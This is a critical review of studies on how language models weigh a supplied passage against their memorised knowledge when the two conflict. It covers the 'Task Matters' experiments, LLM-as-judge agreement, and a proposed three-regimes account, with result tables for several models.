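*Task Matters*, by Kaiser Sun, Fan Bai and Mark Dredze, keeps the conflict constant and changes what the model has to do with it. The researchers first found out which of several answers a model endorsed. They then gave it a passage that agreed with that answer, a passage that plausibly contradicted it, or one that GPT-4o had rewritten to be implausible. With each passage, the model had one of these tasks:

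- copy the sentence that answers the question;
- answer only from the passage;
- answer only from memory;
- combine the passage with memory and report both answers;
- read two conflicting passages and report both answers.

These are Qwen2.5 7B's scores on the first three tasks. The copying score measures overlap with an acceptable sentence, and the other two scores are percentages of correct choices among four options.

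| Task | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Use only the passage | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Use only memory | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |

Conflict hardly affected copying. It did affect the second task, even though the model was instructed to use only the passage. GPT-5.2 also scored about 31 points lower on that task with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. In the memory task, the model instead erred by following passages it should have ignored. GPT-5.2 fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted its memory, but only to 71.8% when the passage was implausible. The same model can therefore appear to rely too much on its memory or too much on the passage, depending on the task.

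This fits the results for triples, since data-to-text generation is much closer to copying than to answering questions. But copying differs from the other tasks in format and scoring as well as in the knowledge it needs. The agreeing and contradicting passages are also different texts, so some of the contradicting ones may be harder to understand.

The filter for what a model believes is also imperfect because it relies on yes-or-no verdicts on given answers, and a model can endorse an answer that it would not choose itself. Mistral 7B chose its supposed belief only 63% of the time when told to answer from memory, even with a passage that supported it. The researchers repeated the analysis on items that each model had answered correctly with the agreeing passage, and the drops remained. However, that selection fixes the score for agreeing passages at 100%, so any lucky answers among them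 would produce a drop on their own.

One result in an appendix contradicts the main finding. In the main experiment, Mistral 7B scored 65.3% with agreeing passages and 28.5% with plausible contradictions. When the researchers varied how forcefully they told it to use only the passage, it scored 44–46% with agreeing passages and 54–58% with plausible contradictions. The pattern reversed for this model and task under all three wordings, although the researchers write that it held overall. Results from the other models still support the finding, though its size probably depends on details of the prompt.

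Models followed the contradicting passage more when it included an explanation. For Qwen2.5 7B, adding the explanation raised accuracy on the passage-only task from 47.2% to 57.4% and lowered it on the memory-only task from 48.5% to 28.1%. Repeating the original passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation raised passage-only accuracy about as much and lowered memory-only accuracy less.

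### What this means for judges

*Task Matters* also examined GPT-4o as a judge, because comparing an answer with a reference is a passage-only task. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's average kappa with two human annotators was 0.79, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.90. In one disagreement, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The tested model repeated this advice, as its task required, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because it was dangerous.

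With 50 answers, the difference between the two kappas reflects only a handful of verdicts, some of which may be unrelated to memory. Lee and colleagues' swapped references are much stronger evidence. Besides the overall effect, they found that judges made more errors when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one.

*Task Matters* suggests that stronger models may be more biased as judges, citing GPT-5.2's steep fall on the memory-only task. But GPT-5.2 fell there because it followed the passage too readily, and a judge with that habit would accept whatever reference it received. Its drop on the passage-only task would be a better argument, though GPT-5 lost less than three points in the direct test by Lee and colleagues, which counts against the claim.

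### The three-regimes account

In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata proposed that studies disagree about how stubborn models are because they have examined three different situations, or "regimes", each with its own main influence:

1. The model sees one document and nothing that brings up its own answer. The quality of the document decides.
2. The model's own answer and the document are both present. How well the model knows the fact decides.
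3. The instruction names the source to use. The instruction decides.

This is a useful warning against comparing experiments with different prompts, but the new experiments support only part of it. They used 450 questions in three groups, from obscure to famous by Wikipedia page views. In the first situation, one false sentence preceded the question. In the second, the model had already answered, and a new message said that a source disagreed. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer, in per cent:

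| Model | Document alone: obscure | Document alone: famous | After answering: obscure | After answering: famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

The evidence for the first regime is indirect because the experiment never varied the quality of the documents. One of the four contradictions Jeripity Venkata sets out to resolve is between two results from the same study. The reference given for one side has the identifier of the paper by Xie and colleagues, who reported both results and explained the difference. Llama also resisted false documents about famous facts when they were the only context it was given, which the account did not predict. Jeripity Venkata attributes this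 partly to absurd replacements, such as naming an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

The second regime has better support, since four of the five models kept their earlier answers clearly more often for famous facts than for obscure ones. It is less clear that they did so from memory, because the earlier answer was now part of the conversation and the test cannot distinguish copying it from recalling the fact. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 84.0% of the time when its earlier answer appeared in the conversation as its own message, but 98.2% of the time when the prompt merely stated what it had said before.

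Fame also affects whether a model knows a fact. Without a document, the five models answered 40–62% of the questions correctly, and the main analysis did not account for this. In the single-message version, Llama adopted the false answer for 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. Part of the effect of fame may therefore come from how many facts a model knows rather than how firmly it holds them.

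Other studies reach different conclusions about which facts are hardest to override with false documents. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that false documents swayed models more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change often, and that how often a fact changes predicted the outcome better than fame did. Jeripity Venkata used the number of edits to a Wikidata entry to measure change and found no effect. The explanation offered is that the 450 questions are mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, where edits rarely mean the answer has changed. That is reasonable, but it means the account does not yet predict what happens with changing facts.

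The paper's discussion also overstates how often GPT-5.5 adopts false answers about famous facts after it has already answered. The discussion gives the rate as 94.6%, but in the results that is the rate for obscure facts, and the rate for famous facts is 71.0%.

The third regime has the clearest evidence, because models told to use only the document almost always did. In Jeripity Venkata's later study of eight models, the instruction worked 95–99% of the time. But these documents stated the answer in one sentence, so the task was close to copying. *Task Matters*, which the account cites as its basis for this regime, gave models a similar instruction, and they still lost accuracy when the passage contradicted what they had learned. Telling a model which source to use therefore does not guarantee that it will use that source correctly when the answer takes more than a lookup.
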